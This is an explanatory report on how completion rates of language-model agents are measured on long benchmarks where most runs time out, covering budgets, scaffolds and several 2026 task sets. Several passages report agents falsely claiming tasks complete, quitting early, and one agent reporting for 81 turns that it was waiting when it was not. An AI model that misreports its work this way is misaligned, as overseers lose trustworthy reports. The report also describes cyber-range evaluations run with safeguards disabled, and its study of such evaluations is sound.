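# Completion rates of language-model agents on long tasks that mostly time out

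## Timeouts, completion rates and why evaluators set tasks that most runs will not finish

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work on a task. The model issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, often hundreds of times. Evaluators measure agents by the share of tasks they finish. In some newer task sets, the tasks are so long or the limits so tight that most attempts end before the agent reaches the goal, and completion rates fall to a few per cent or zero. Rates this low are hard to estimate and even harder to compare between models.

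*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 46 tasks to carry out in a computer terminal. One task is to speed up the query optimiser of DuckDB, a database program, without breaking its results. The agent reads code, patches it, times some queries and patches again. If it is still working after 90 minutes, the run ends and a grading program inspects the files as they stand. The agent may have been one patch short of the goal, or stuck since the first ten minutes. Most of the unfinished runs that Li and colleagues report timed out like this.

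### What a completion rate counts

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, lasting until the agent finishes, stops or reaches a limit called the budget. Evaluators set the budget in clock time, steps, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for). A run is a timeout if the budget runs out while the agent is still working, and an early exit if the agent ends the run with budget left and the goal not reached. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an early exit in which an agent with a research paper to produce declared the project complete seven hours before its deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again, and with more than half of its money for model calls unspent.

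Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. Li and colleagues use "harness error" for exceptions other than timeouts, such as a fault at the model provider or in the grader. The harness is the software that runs the evaluation.

Evaluators do not all use these terms the same way. *Setting Limits*, a manual page for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "early exit" for a run that hits a limit. Li and colleagues call such a run a timeout. *RestoreBench* (2026), a test in which agents repair failed power-flow calculations for electricity grids, gives separate statuses to runs that use up their ten permitted interventions and runs that pass 2,400 seconds, though both are timeouts in the wider sense.

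Reaching the goal can be a matter of degree. Li and colleagues divide each task into $K$ subtasks, give each a score $r_k$ between 0 and 1 and a weight $w_k$, and take the weighted average as the reward for the run:

$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

Li and colleagues count a run as complete if its reward $R$ is at least 0.95. If a task's $K$ subtasks have equal weights and are scored pass or fail, one failure leaves $R = 1 - 1/K$. This is below 0.95 whenever a task has fewer than 20 subtasks, and Li and colleagues describe theirs as a small set. The relaxed threshold therefore mostly admits runs that fall slightly short on a subtask with a graded score or miss one with little weight. It still matters, since the best model's completion rate is 28.3% at 0.95 and 19.6% at full reward.

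The completion rate is the share of started runs that reach the goal within the budget, and its usual level for a task set is called the base rate. The rate depends on which runs evaluators count and how they treat unfinished ones. One analysis in *CheckerBench* (2026), where agents write programs that search code for defects, keeps all 300 tasks in the denominator and counts an unfinished run as a failure. *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data-science competitions, has a stricter rule and counts a run that exceeds its time limit as a timeout even if the agent left a submission. Evaluators sometimes repeat runs that had technical problems and leave the originals out of the count. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) repeated every run in which a single call to the model hit a 90-minute limit.

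A completion rate makes sense only for tasks with a terminal state. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) distinguishes these tasks from the continuous operation of a business, which an agent can do well or badly but cannot complete.

### An agent, a task set, a scaffold and a budget

In September 2025 OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that seemed to put its agent OB-1 at the top of the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, an earlier set of shorter terminal tasks. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the developer had replaced the prescribed time limits with a flat 30 minutes per task. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, so OB-1 got more time on 75 tasks, the same time on two and less on three. The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote because "timeouts affect task difficulty", and restored OB-1 to first place after OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct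 limits.

A completion rate depends on the agent, task set, scaffold and budget together, so crediting it to the model alone leaves out most of the conditions. The scaffold, which several papers also call the harness, is the software around the model that writes its prompts, gives it tools and condenses its history.

The time or step limit can greatly change results on the same tasks. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives agents 12 minutes for each of 25 tasks from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, instead of the original 90, so its results on them are not directly comparable with those at the original limit. On the web tasks of *Odysseys* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earned a perfect score 44.5% of the time within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. The limit can also change how models rank. On the engineering tasks of *OWE-Bench* (2026),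 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one, but trailed it by 10 points at the full limit. Part of the explanation may be that an agent that knows its limit can plan around it from the first step.

Scaffolds vary as much. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 20 large software projects, using both the model makers' own command-line products and an open-source scaffold, Terminus 2. The prompts differed between the two settings, and so did the amount of text a model could take in at once. GPT-5.5's limit was 400,000 tokens in OpenAI's product and a million in Terminus 2. Evaluators can also keep a run from ending early. According to a leaderboard note quoted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time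 was up on PostTrainBench, another agent benchmark.

Time limits also differ in what they count. Inspect has a limit on total time and a separate limit on working time, which excludes time spent waiting for an overloaded provider. *CheckerBench* excludes time spent in queues and maintenance pauses. Li and colleagues report an average of 88.9 minutes per run under their 90-minute budget, but the average for one model, Hy3, is 176.1 minutes. Either the reported time includes time that the budget doesn't count, or Hy3 was given more time than the other models.

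### The length a task needs and the length a run takes

A long run is weak evidence that the task was long. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the required horizon of a task from the realised horizon of a run, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one of their cases, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where a code repository was, copy it and start a server, which required one message and a few commands. The agent renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions with nothing copied.

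The required length of a task must therefore be measured independently of the agents' own runs. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses human time. It pays skilled professionals to do its tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that a capable newcomer to the project could do in two hours. Desai and colleagues give estimates of 40 to 400 expert hours for tasks on which their agents get 2 to 10 hours. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) varies the intrinsic length of tasks and tracks how the mix of failures changes.

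The realised length of runs is easier to collect, but it is easy to misread. An average run in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench has 239 episodes (rounds of command and response) and lasts 88.9 minutes. Most runs hit a 90-minute cap, so the average duration largely reflects the cap, and how long the agents would have needed is unknown. Statisticians call this censoring. A higher episode count also doesn't imply more completed tasks. GPT-5.4 took 302 episodes per task, compared with 208 for GPT-5.5, and completed fewer tasks. The same timeout label can mean that the task needed more time than the limit allowed or that the agent wasted time that would have been sufficient.

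### Why runs have limits

The Inspect manual recommends limits on agent runs because a model may go on with "no realistic prospect" of completing its task, or a command may hang indefinitely. According to the manual, runs that hit a limit are still scored, nearly always as "incorrect".

The other common reason for limits is cost. *RestoreBench* sets limits to end overlong workflows and to keep running time and model charges from becoming prohibitive. A single run is not very expensive. Li and colleagues estimate an average of $10.79, ranging from $3.62 for the cheapest model to $25.77 for the most expensive, and AISI reports an average of about $10 and a maximum of less than $60 under a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI explains that the expense comes from scale, because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several repeats of each. Running 17 models once on each of 46 tasks takes 782 runs,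 which would cost roughly $8,400 at Li and colleagues' average. When only a few per cent of runs finish, one run per task leaves very few completions to count.

Sometimes the time limit is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. *TML-Bench* uses budgets of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds because it treats producing a quick baseline and improving it by iteration as different capabilities. Wang and colleagues include the budget in the definition of a task, along with the goal, the conditions that must stay true and the actions the agent may take. Under that definition, an agent that needs 91 minutes has not completed a task with a 90-minute budget.

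Counting a timed-out run as a failure makes sense for someone who wants to buy 90 minutes of work, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model can do the job at all. For the second purpose, McFadyen and colleagues warn that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget, and they compare tight limits to evaluating a human expert under severe time pressure. Much of the disagreement over low completion rates is about which of these two purposes the evaluation was meant to serve.

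### Why the tasks are long

Desai and colleagues argue that if people now claim AI systems can do work that takes engineers days or weeks, a test made of small, isolated repairs cannot check those claims.

Short tasks also become less useful once strong models finish nearly all of them, because the scores no longer separate those models or show whether the next one is better. McFadyen and colleagues describe the move to harder and longer tasks as a response to this saturation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that saturation occurred in AISI's suite of self-contained cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, though each takes an expert eight hours or more. AISI is now developing harder evaluations to keep pace.

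However, a task set hard enough to leave room for later models may do a poor job of ranking current ones. Li and colleagues point to "substantial headroom for improvement" in their results, but at full reward ten of their 17 models tie at zero. One way around this is to use a mean score instead of a completion count. The leaderboard in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* does this, giving models up to 20 hours per task and reporting the mean score over five runs as its headline number.

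Even a rare success matters when evaluators test for dangerous capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to look at results for both large and small budgets, because the former indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve and the latter bear on misuse by people with fewer resources. An actor with money can also run an agent many times. If each run independently has a 2% chance of success, a hundred runs produce at least one success with probability $1 - 0.98^{100}$, about 87%.

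Such rare successes are hard to observe directly. If a single run succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ runs on average. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, a commentary on work by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, notes that for some tasks this could mean repeating hours of work hundreds of thousands of times. Phuong and colleagues therefore use intermediate stages instead when no run succeeds.

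### Scoring at a fixed budget, at a plateau or under a cap

In a July 2026 note reviewing the available measures, METR treats an agent's score as a function $s_A(x)$ of expenditure $x$, which may be money, tokens or time. When the score is the probability of completing a task, a completion rate is an estimate of one point on the curve.

Scoring at a fixed expenditure means choosing a value $\bar{x}$ and reporting $s_A(\bar{x})$. Most evaluators do this, and it is good enough if the curve flattens early. If the curve is still rising at $\bar{x}$, the result depends partly on the choice of $\bar{x}$. Scoring at a plateau means raising the expenditure until more of it adds little, and reporting the score there. METR's researchers aimed for this when measuring time horizons, setting token limits high enough for success rates to level off. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human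 working time, that it completes with a given probability. Some curves never level off, and the evaluator can then only report the score at the highest expenditure that seems reasonable. When most runs in an evaluation time out, a plateau is at least doubtful, although it remains possible if the agents are going in circles and would time out at any expenditure.

The note also warns about reading the whole curve off existing runs. Retrospectively cutting an hour-long run at ten minutes gives the same result as a real ten-minute run only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on how long it expects to have. The *CheckerBench* figures for time budgets of 10 to 50 minutes come from such cuts, so they show what agents had finished by each time, but not how they would have worked under a shorter deadline.

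Evaluators can also set the budget below the plateau on purpose. AISI limits runs in its cyber suite to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. METR's note cites this as an example of a cap that keeps scores distinguishable, and quotes AISI's remark that without it success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to a chosen level, so calculating one requires failures. In a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours, a strong model's success rate may never drop that far.

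AISI acknowledges that its token cap artificially lowers success rates and understates what the models can do. On its simulated networks, where tasks are longer, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that more would still help. The cap also affects the measured trend over time. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days with a smaller budget.

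### How Li and colleagues built their task set

Each task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench starts from a realistic piece of professional work, such as an audit of climate data or the repair of a test for robot mapping. Li and colleagues build a complete software project around this work, deliberately break the project, and add a weak baseline program, a reference solution and a hidden grader. The checks that the agent can see cover file formats and a few simple examples, and carry little weight. Most of the reward depends on hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values or injected noise, so an agent cannot score well by patching only what it sees. The reference solution must earn a reward of 1.0 when fully graded by the hidden grader.

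To set the difficulty, they ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeatedly with 90 minutes per run, and altered the tasks until they were "challenging but still solvable in principle". They generated 120 candidate tasks with quality filtering and kept 46. The final evaluation has the same time limit. Tuning the tasks on a single model may bias later comparisons that include it.

The reference solution proves that some final state of the files earns full reward and that a script can produce it, so "solvable in principle" means less than it might seem to. The script does not have to diagnose the project's problems, which is most of the agent's work. Li and colleagues do not require that any agent or person has found the solution from scratch in 90 minutes.

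Desai and colleagues' procedure leaves a similar gap. They accept a task only if the reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. They then pilot it, typically with three runs, and read the logs to distinguish failures of capability from failures caused by ambiguous instructions, broken environments or unreliable graders. Three runs may well expose a missing dependency, but they give little evidence about whether an agent can finish within the limit, because at a true completion rate of 10% all three would fail 73% of the time.

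### Tasks meant to run out the clock, and tasks that merely do

Microsoft describes a clear case of tasks that are meant to time out. Its agents watch for an event, such as a share price passing $300, in a simulation that lasts ten minutes by default. In 20 of the 100 tasks the event never happens. The designers included these tasks to penalise agents that announce the event just before the end whether or not it has happened. An agent that is still watching when time runs out on one of them has acted correctly, so it would be a mistake to count it with ordinary timeouts.

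AISI also caps tokens deliberately, but it does so to keep time horizons measurable, and the cap does not make most runs fail. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap.

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and SWE-Marathon give their aims as difficulty, realism and solvability, and neither lists timeouts as a goal. Li and colleagues could have foreseen timeouts, since tasks tuned to be hard for a model in 90 minutes were likely to produce many runs that last 90 minutes. But that doesn't mean they intended them, and intent affects how to interpret a low completion rate. If an evaluator designs tasks so that most runs fail, a low rate mainly confirms that the design worked. If the evaluator meant the tasks to be solvable within the limit, a low rate is either a finding about the agents or a sign that the limit was too short, and readers can't tell which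 from the rate alone.

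## Observed completion rates and how unfinished runs end

Completion rates published in 2026 for long agent tasks range from zero to 100%, and unfinished runs end differently across task sets. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, most unfinished runs hit the time limit. In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), agents handled health-care cases for simulated patients, and most unfinished runs ended because the agent stopped. On *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a set of desktop-computer tasks from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, completion falls as tasks get longer. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), one OpenAI model never solved a simulated company network and a later one solved it every time.

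| Task set | Date | Budget per run | Tasks and runs | Completion rate | Unfinished runs ended by the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 15 models | July 2026 | 90 minutes | 46 tasks, 690 runs | 4.3% (30 runs) | 78% (518 of 660) |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 17 models | October 2026 | 90 minutes | 46 tasks, 782 runs | 6.4% (50 runs) | no consistent figure |
| BABA-Bench, 14 models | November 2026 | 150 actions | 47 tasks, 1,974 runs | 46.7% (921 runs) | 21% (219 of 1,053) |
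| OSWORLD 2.0, best configuration | 2026 | 500 steps | 108 tasks | 20.6% | at most 26% (calculated from mean run length) |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | – | 1 task, 12 runs | 12 of 12 | none unfinished |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | – | 1 task, 12 runs | 11 of 12 | none (a technical fault ended one run) |
| Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | – | 1 task | 0 | – |

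A dash marks a missing figure.

### Timeouts on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Li and colleagues published results for 15 models in July 2026 and for 17 in October. In the October version, 50 of 782 runs reached a reward of 0.95. The best model completed 13 of the 46 tasks, and the other 16 models together completed 37 of their 736 runs. Ten models did not reach full reward on any task.

In the July results, GPT-5.5 led with seven completed tasks. Three models completed three tasks each, five completed two, four completed one and two completed none. With one run per task, each completion is worth 2.2 percentage points, so one more success would have tied a model that completed one task with the five that completed two. The overall completion rate rose from 4.3% to 6.4% between the versions, and the rise seems to come from the two added models. If the July counts carried over unchanged, those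 two models account for 20 of the 50 completions and finished 22% of their runs.

Li and colleagues also sort the unfinished runs by how they ended, and report that 79% (518 of 660) timed out. But the October version has 732 unfinished runs (782 runs less 50 completions). The total of 660 matches the July version, in which 15 models on 46 tasks made 690 runs and 30 succeeded. The breakdown in the October version therefore seems to be left over from July and to omit the two models added later.

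The missing runs could change the share of timeouts somewhat. If the July runs carried over, the added models contributed 72 unfinished runs. Timeouts would still be a large majority, at 71% if none of those 72 timed out and 81% if all of them did. But some of the data changed between versions. Hy3's average time per task, for example, rose from 91.3 minutes in July to 176.1.

The other unfinished runs in July were 124 early exits and 18 harness errors. Timeouts were the most common ending for every model, and few timed-out runs came close to success. Their mean reward ranged from 0.10 to 0.35 across models. Of all 660 unfinished runs, 227 scored below 0.05 and 150 scored at least half of the full reward. Of those 150, 73 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, which is more than twice the number of completed runs.

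Early exits had, if anything, slightly higher rewards than timeouts. Their mean reward was 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code, 0.42 for MiniMax M3, and between 0.22 and 0.39 for most other models. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, with a mean of 0.11. Li and colleagues often interpret early exits as overconfidence, and they count 14 "false finishes", in which an agent stopped with a reward of at least 0.75. Half of these come from one task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer on four matters with about 600 documents. Seven models stopped there at rewards between 0.80 and 0.87, each with roughly 20 minutes left. Since they all stopped at nearly the same point, something about the task probably contributed, perhaps a few questions that every model answered wrongly without any sign of the error.

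The average length of a model's runs is a poor indicator of how well it did, because a run can be short when the agent finishes or when it gives up. Grok 4.20 had the shortest average in July, 69.5 minutes, but completed nothing and had the lowest mean reward. GPT-5.5 had the next shortest, 72.9 minutes, and completed the most.

The timeout label also covers quite different situations. Four of the 46 tasks are games, including one in which the agent plays chess against a superhuman program and earns its score by surviving as long as it can. A run in which the agent is still playing at 90 minutes and a run in which it has half-repaired a climate-data program are both recorded as timeouts if the reward is below 0.95.

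### Agents that stop early on BABA-Bench

In one BABA-Bench case, a patient covered by two public insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which programme pays, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. It gets information by contacting simulated clinics, insurers and suppliers, some of which don't answer the first time. Vasudevan and colleagues built 47 such cases from real ones and used a program to check that each has a permitted way to reach all the required outcomes. They ran 14 models three times on each case. Each run allows up to 150 actions, and the prompt shows the agent how many remain.

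Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs (46.7%). The completion rate falls to 33.8% if a run must also follow the rules, for example by getting the patient's consent before sharing records. In 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs (71%), the agent closed the case with required work still open. Only 219 incomplete runs reached the action limit, and at least 90 did neither.

In 97% of the runs that stopped early, the agent had performed at least one operation, such as submitting an order. Whether incomplete runs stopped early or ran out of actions depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash used an average of 46 actions, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs and reached the outcomes in only 7.8%. Both models had the same tasks and action budget, so testing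 only one of them would give a misleading picture of how agents' incomplete runs end.

Agents end a case with a written summary, and reviewers who didn't know the model or the result sorted these summaries by what they claimed. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 came from runs that had not reached all the outcomes. Claude Opus 5's claims were correct 88% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 30%. These counts are less reliable than the completion counts, which a program produces without human judgement. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and other reviewers settled the disagreements.

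False claims of completion account for a minority of the early exits. Even if all 233 came from runs that the agent ended early, they would make up less than a third of the 744 early exits. In most of the others, the agent stopped without clearly claiming success. Another 34% of all the summaries mixed finished and unfinished work. So overconfidence, which Li and colleagues often see in early exits, doesn't explain most of the early exits on BABA-Bench.

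The two benchmarks differ so much partly because of where their limits are set. In the July results from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, an average run took about 85 of its 90 minutes. On BABA-Bench, the models averaged between 46 and 127 of the 150 actions allowed, and most averaged below 90. An agent with plenty of budget left has more opportunity to stop early. If Li and colleagues had allowed nine hours instead of 90 minutes, some of their timeouts would presumably have become completions and others early exits, but we can't tell from the published counts how many of each.

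In both sets, the agent also cannot see the full standard that the grader applies, which may encourage stopping. BABA-Bench agents get a brief and a running file of what they have found, but the file doesn't list the required outcomes. An agent that has finished the obvious work may see no sign that anything is missing.

### Completion by task length on OSWORLD 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* contains 108 office, design and research tasks that agents carry out on a real desktop. In one task, an agent files an expense claim by reading a guide, collecting receipts from an email account and checking them against a bank record, and it has to react when a new message changes the situation partway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest thinking level with several tool calls allowed per step, completed 20.6% of tasks within 500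 steps. That percentage matches 22 of 107 tasks but no whole number out of 108, so one run may be missing.

The developers sorted the tasks by how long annotators expected a person to need. On tasks of under 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24%. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model in the plot completed more than 10%, and beyond 163 minutes none completed any. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, so agents were doing much of the work without finishing.

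The trend supports a weaker claim than the developers' description of task length as a "hard limit" for current agents. The 108 tasks are divided among several time ranges, so each range holds a limited number of tasks, and agents with a low but nonzero success rate could complete none of the tasks in a range by chance. The longer tasks may also differ in kind as well as in length. The developers point out that agents often struggle with tasks that people find easy, so expected human time is only a rough guide to difficulty for an agent.

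The step limit was probably not what ended most of the failed runs by the leading agents. A run that reaches the limit has used 500 steps. If a fraction $f$ of runs reach it, the average run must take at least $500f$ steps, even if all the other runs take none. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps in its best configuration, which gives

$$f \le \frac{103}{500} \approx 0.21$$

At most 21% of its runs can have reached the limit, and about 21% completed the task, so at least 58% ended before the limit without completing it. GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps and completed 13.0% of tasks, and the same calculation gives about 68%. In this respect both resemble the agents on BABA-Bench more than those on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. The calculation doesn't distinguish runs that the agent stopped from runs that a technical fault ended. It is also of little use for models with long average runs. Claude Opus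 4.7, for example, averaged 318 steps when it made one call per step, so up to 64% of its runs could have reached the limit.

The calculation also does not explain the zero completion rate on the longest tasks. Agents are most likely to run out of steps on long tasks, so the few runs that reached the limit could all have been on those tasks.

### Zero Energy, from no completions to all of them

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete,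 told The Guardian.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the goal in any attempt. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* dates GPT-5.6 Sol to July and GPT-6.2 Astra to mid-November, about four months later.

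Rates had changed less sharply on The Last Ones, an easier AISI simulation. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report, gives 3 completions in 10 attempts for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and 6 in 10 for a newer one. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. On Zero Energy, nobody could have predicted what came next from GPT-5.6 Sol's result alone. The press accounts from Help Net Security and Engadget don't give its number of attempts, and zero completions in two attempts would be much weaker evidence than zero in twenty.

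AISI says the two Astra models solved the range "in every completed run", meaning every run that reached its end. A completion rate, however, counts every run that started. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that reached the end, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Its completion rate is therefore 11 of 11 or 11 of 12, depending on whether the interrupted run counts. GPT-6.2 Astra had no interrupted runs, so it solved the range in every run it started.

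Excluding a run that broke for technical reasons is defensible, because the fault isn't evidence about the model's ability, but it can bias the completion rate when runs are long. If faults are equally likely in every hour, a 42.6-hour run is nearly three times as exposed to them as a 15.4-hour run. A model's slowest runs are therefore the most likely to be excluded, and they may also be the least likely to succeed. Excluding one run out of 12 doesn't change the overall result here, but excluding runs from an evaluation with many faults could make a slow agent look more reliable than it is.

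A more serious caveat is that the 12 out of 12 applies to an easier task than the one AISI designed. A configuration error in the simulated network's router gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". According to Diario TI, AISI's own review had missed the error. Nobody knows what the rate would have been from the intended starting point. AISI plans to correct the error and test one starting position outside the network and one inside. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same version, the error doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better.

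Help Net Security lists further conditions that made the task easier than an attack on a real organisation would be:

- AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyber misuse disabled.
- The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software updates dated from before September 2026.
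- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that companies accumulate.

AISI notes that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. This matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose completion rate was already 100%.

### How a run ended and why it failed

Li and colleagues conclude from their timeouts that managing a long stretch of work, more than getting individual steps right, "appears to be the binding constraint". They may be right, but agents that keep trying at a task they don't understand would time out about as often.

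The reward at the cutoff doesn't show how much more time an agent needed, because a single correction to a program can make many of the hidden test cases pass at once. A mean of 0.10 to 0.35 therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that timed-out agents were far from finishing.

The agent's actions during the run give better evidence. *OSWORLD 2.0* identifies ten kinds of difficulty in its tasks, such as information that changes during the work. It labels runs by three models according to whether the agent handled the difficulty, failed because of it, or never really faced it. The last label is needed because an agent can fail a task with conflicting records before it opens any of them. Agents did worst when they had to recover or keep track of information that the instructions didn't state. These labels still depend on someone's judgement of what caused the failure, and a run may go wrong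 in several ways before it ends.

Vasudevan and colleagues tested why runs fail by giving two models a verified route through each case and changing nothing else. The share of runs that reached all the outcomes without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. These models mostly lacked a plan, since they could usually carry one out. This could not have been inferred from how the runs ended, because the endings differed between the models even though the same help worked for both. Every incomplete run by Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped before the limit, which looks like a problem with persistence or with judging when the work is done, whereas Muse Spark 1.2 used all its actions in a third of its runs. When the researchers instead removed the delays, deadlines and misleading contacts from the cases, the share fell to 22.0% for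 Gemini 3.7 Flash and 32.6% for Muse Spark 1.2.

It is just as hard to tell from a run's ending whether more time would have saved it. An agent that has stopped won't use a larger budget unless something makes it continue, so a higher limit is unlikely to help the early exits on BABA-Bench. For a timeout, the answer depends on what the agent would have done next, which the record doesn't show. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its Zero Energy runs, and Engadget reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped the runs after five hours, it would have recorded 12 timeouts and no completions.

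## Experiments that change the limit or the length of the task

A low completion rate with many timeouts can occur because the time limit is too short, because the tasks are too long for the agent to keep track of, or because the agent would fail with any amount of time. Evaluators can partly separate these causes by running the same tasks with a longer limit, or by lengthening tasks in a setting where agents don't run out of time.

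### Doubling the step limit on web tasks

On *Odysseys*, a set of 200 tasks on the live web, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of perfect runs rose from 44.5% to 76.5% when the limit was raised from the standard 100 steps to 200. A run is perfect if a judge model finds that it meets every requirement on the task's list, which has about six items on average. One task is to find a recipe, a Dutch oven in a particular colour and a video about installing a dishwasher, and leave each page open in its own tab. At the standard limit, 39% of the model's runs used all 100 steps, and a run of that length took about 30 minutes and cost $2.50.

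Opus 4.6 gained 32 percentage points when the limit was doubled from 100 steps to 200. If extra steps only help runs that the old limit cut off, it could have gained at most 39. It failed 111 tasks at 100 steps and 47 at 200, so the lower limit accounts for more than half of its original failures. Much of the gain came on hard tasks. At 100 steps, the model got perfect results on 98% of the easy tasks and 11% of the hard ones. On a subset of 76 hard tasks, doubling the limit raised its rate of perfect results from about 10% to 64.5%.

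The developers give the 100-step result as both 44.5% and 86 of 200, which is 43%. The 86 looks like a misprint, because their breakdown by difficulty implies 44 perfect runs on easy tasks, 33 on medium ones and 12 on hard ones, for a total of 89, or 44.5%.

The developers calculate that Opus 4.6 would reach 86.0% in the best case, where all 29 runs (14.5%) that still hit the limit at 200 steps eventually succeeded. But adding 14.5 points to the 76.5% of runs that were perfect at 200 steps gives 91.0%. The lower figure is correct only if ten of the 29 runs had already met every requirement and were still working when the limit stopped them. That would also explain why the rate of perfect runs rises by about 0.28 points per step between steps 100 and 180, but by 0.48 points per step over the last 20. If the developers dated each success to the last step of its run, those ten successes would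 be counted at step 200 and account for 5 of the final 9.5 points. Depending on which best case is right, 9% or 14% of the tasks failed for reasons other than a shortage of steps.

Some long runs still failed to finish when given extra steps. On a task about planning a birthday weekend in New York, Opus 4.6 spent 140 of its 200 steps comparing one hotel chain's rates across every weekend in May, and it ran out of steps before writing the summary the user wanted.

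The extra steps did not help Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. It completed one of the 76 hard tasks within 100 steps and no others by 200. Only eight of its runs reached the higher limit, so even if all eight had eventually succeeded, its completion rate would have been 11.8%. The 100-step limit therefore understated the larger model's ability far more than Qwen3.5-9B's.

Opus 4.6 gained another 32 points beyond 100 steps, which was hard to predict from the 100-step results. The developers describe the models' curves as rising steeply between 20 and 70 steps and tapering after about 80, which a reader could easily take for the start of a plateau.

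### What a higher limit can add

The best-case calculation works for any evaluation with published data on how its runs ended. If raising the limit changes only the runs that the old limit stopped, the completion rate can rise by at most those runs' share of the total.

*OSWORLD 2.0* tested agents with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with 500 steps, earned an average partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of tasks.

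The developers conclude that progress on these tasks depends less on longer budgets or larger models than on better agents, ones that can follow a changing screen, remember the state of the whole task and catch their own mistakes. They report that agents spent under 7% of their budget finding and repairing errors. A higher step limit won't correct a flawed result if the agent doesn't check its work.

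A model can also use more inference by reasoning more at each step. When the developers varied the models' reasoning effort, each further gain in completion rate took sharply more tokens. GPT-5.5's completion rate levelled off at about 13%, with less than a fifth of the tokens that Opus used.

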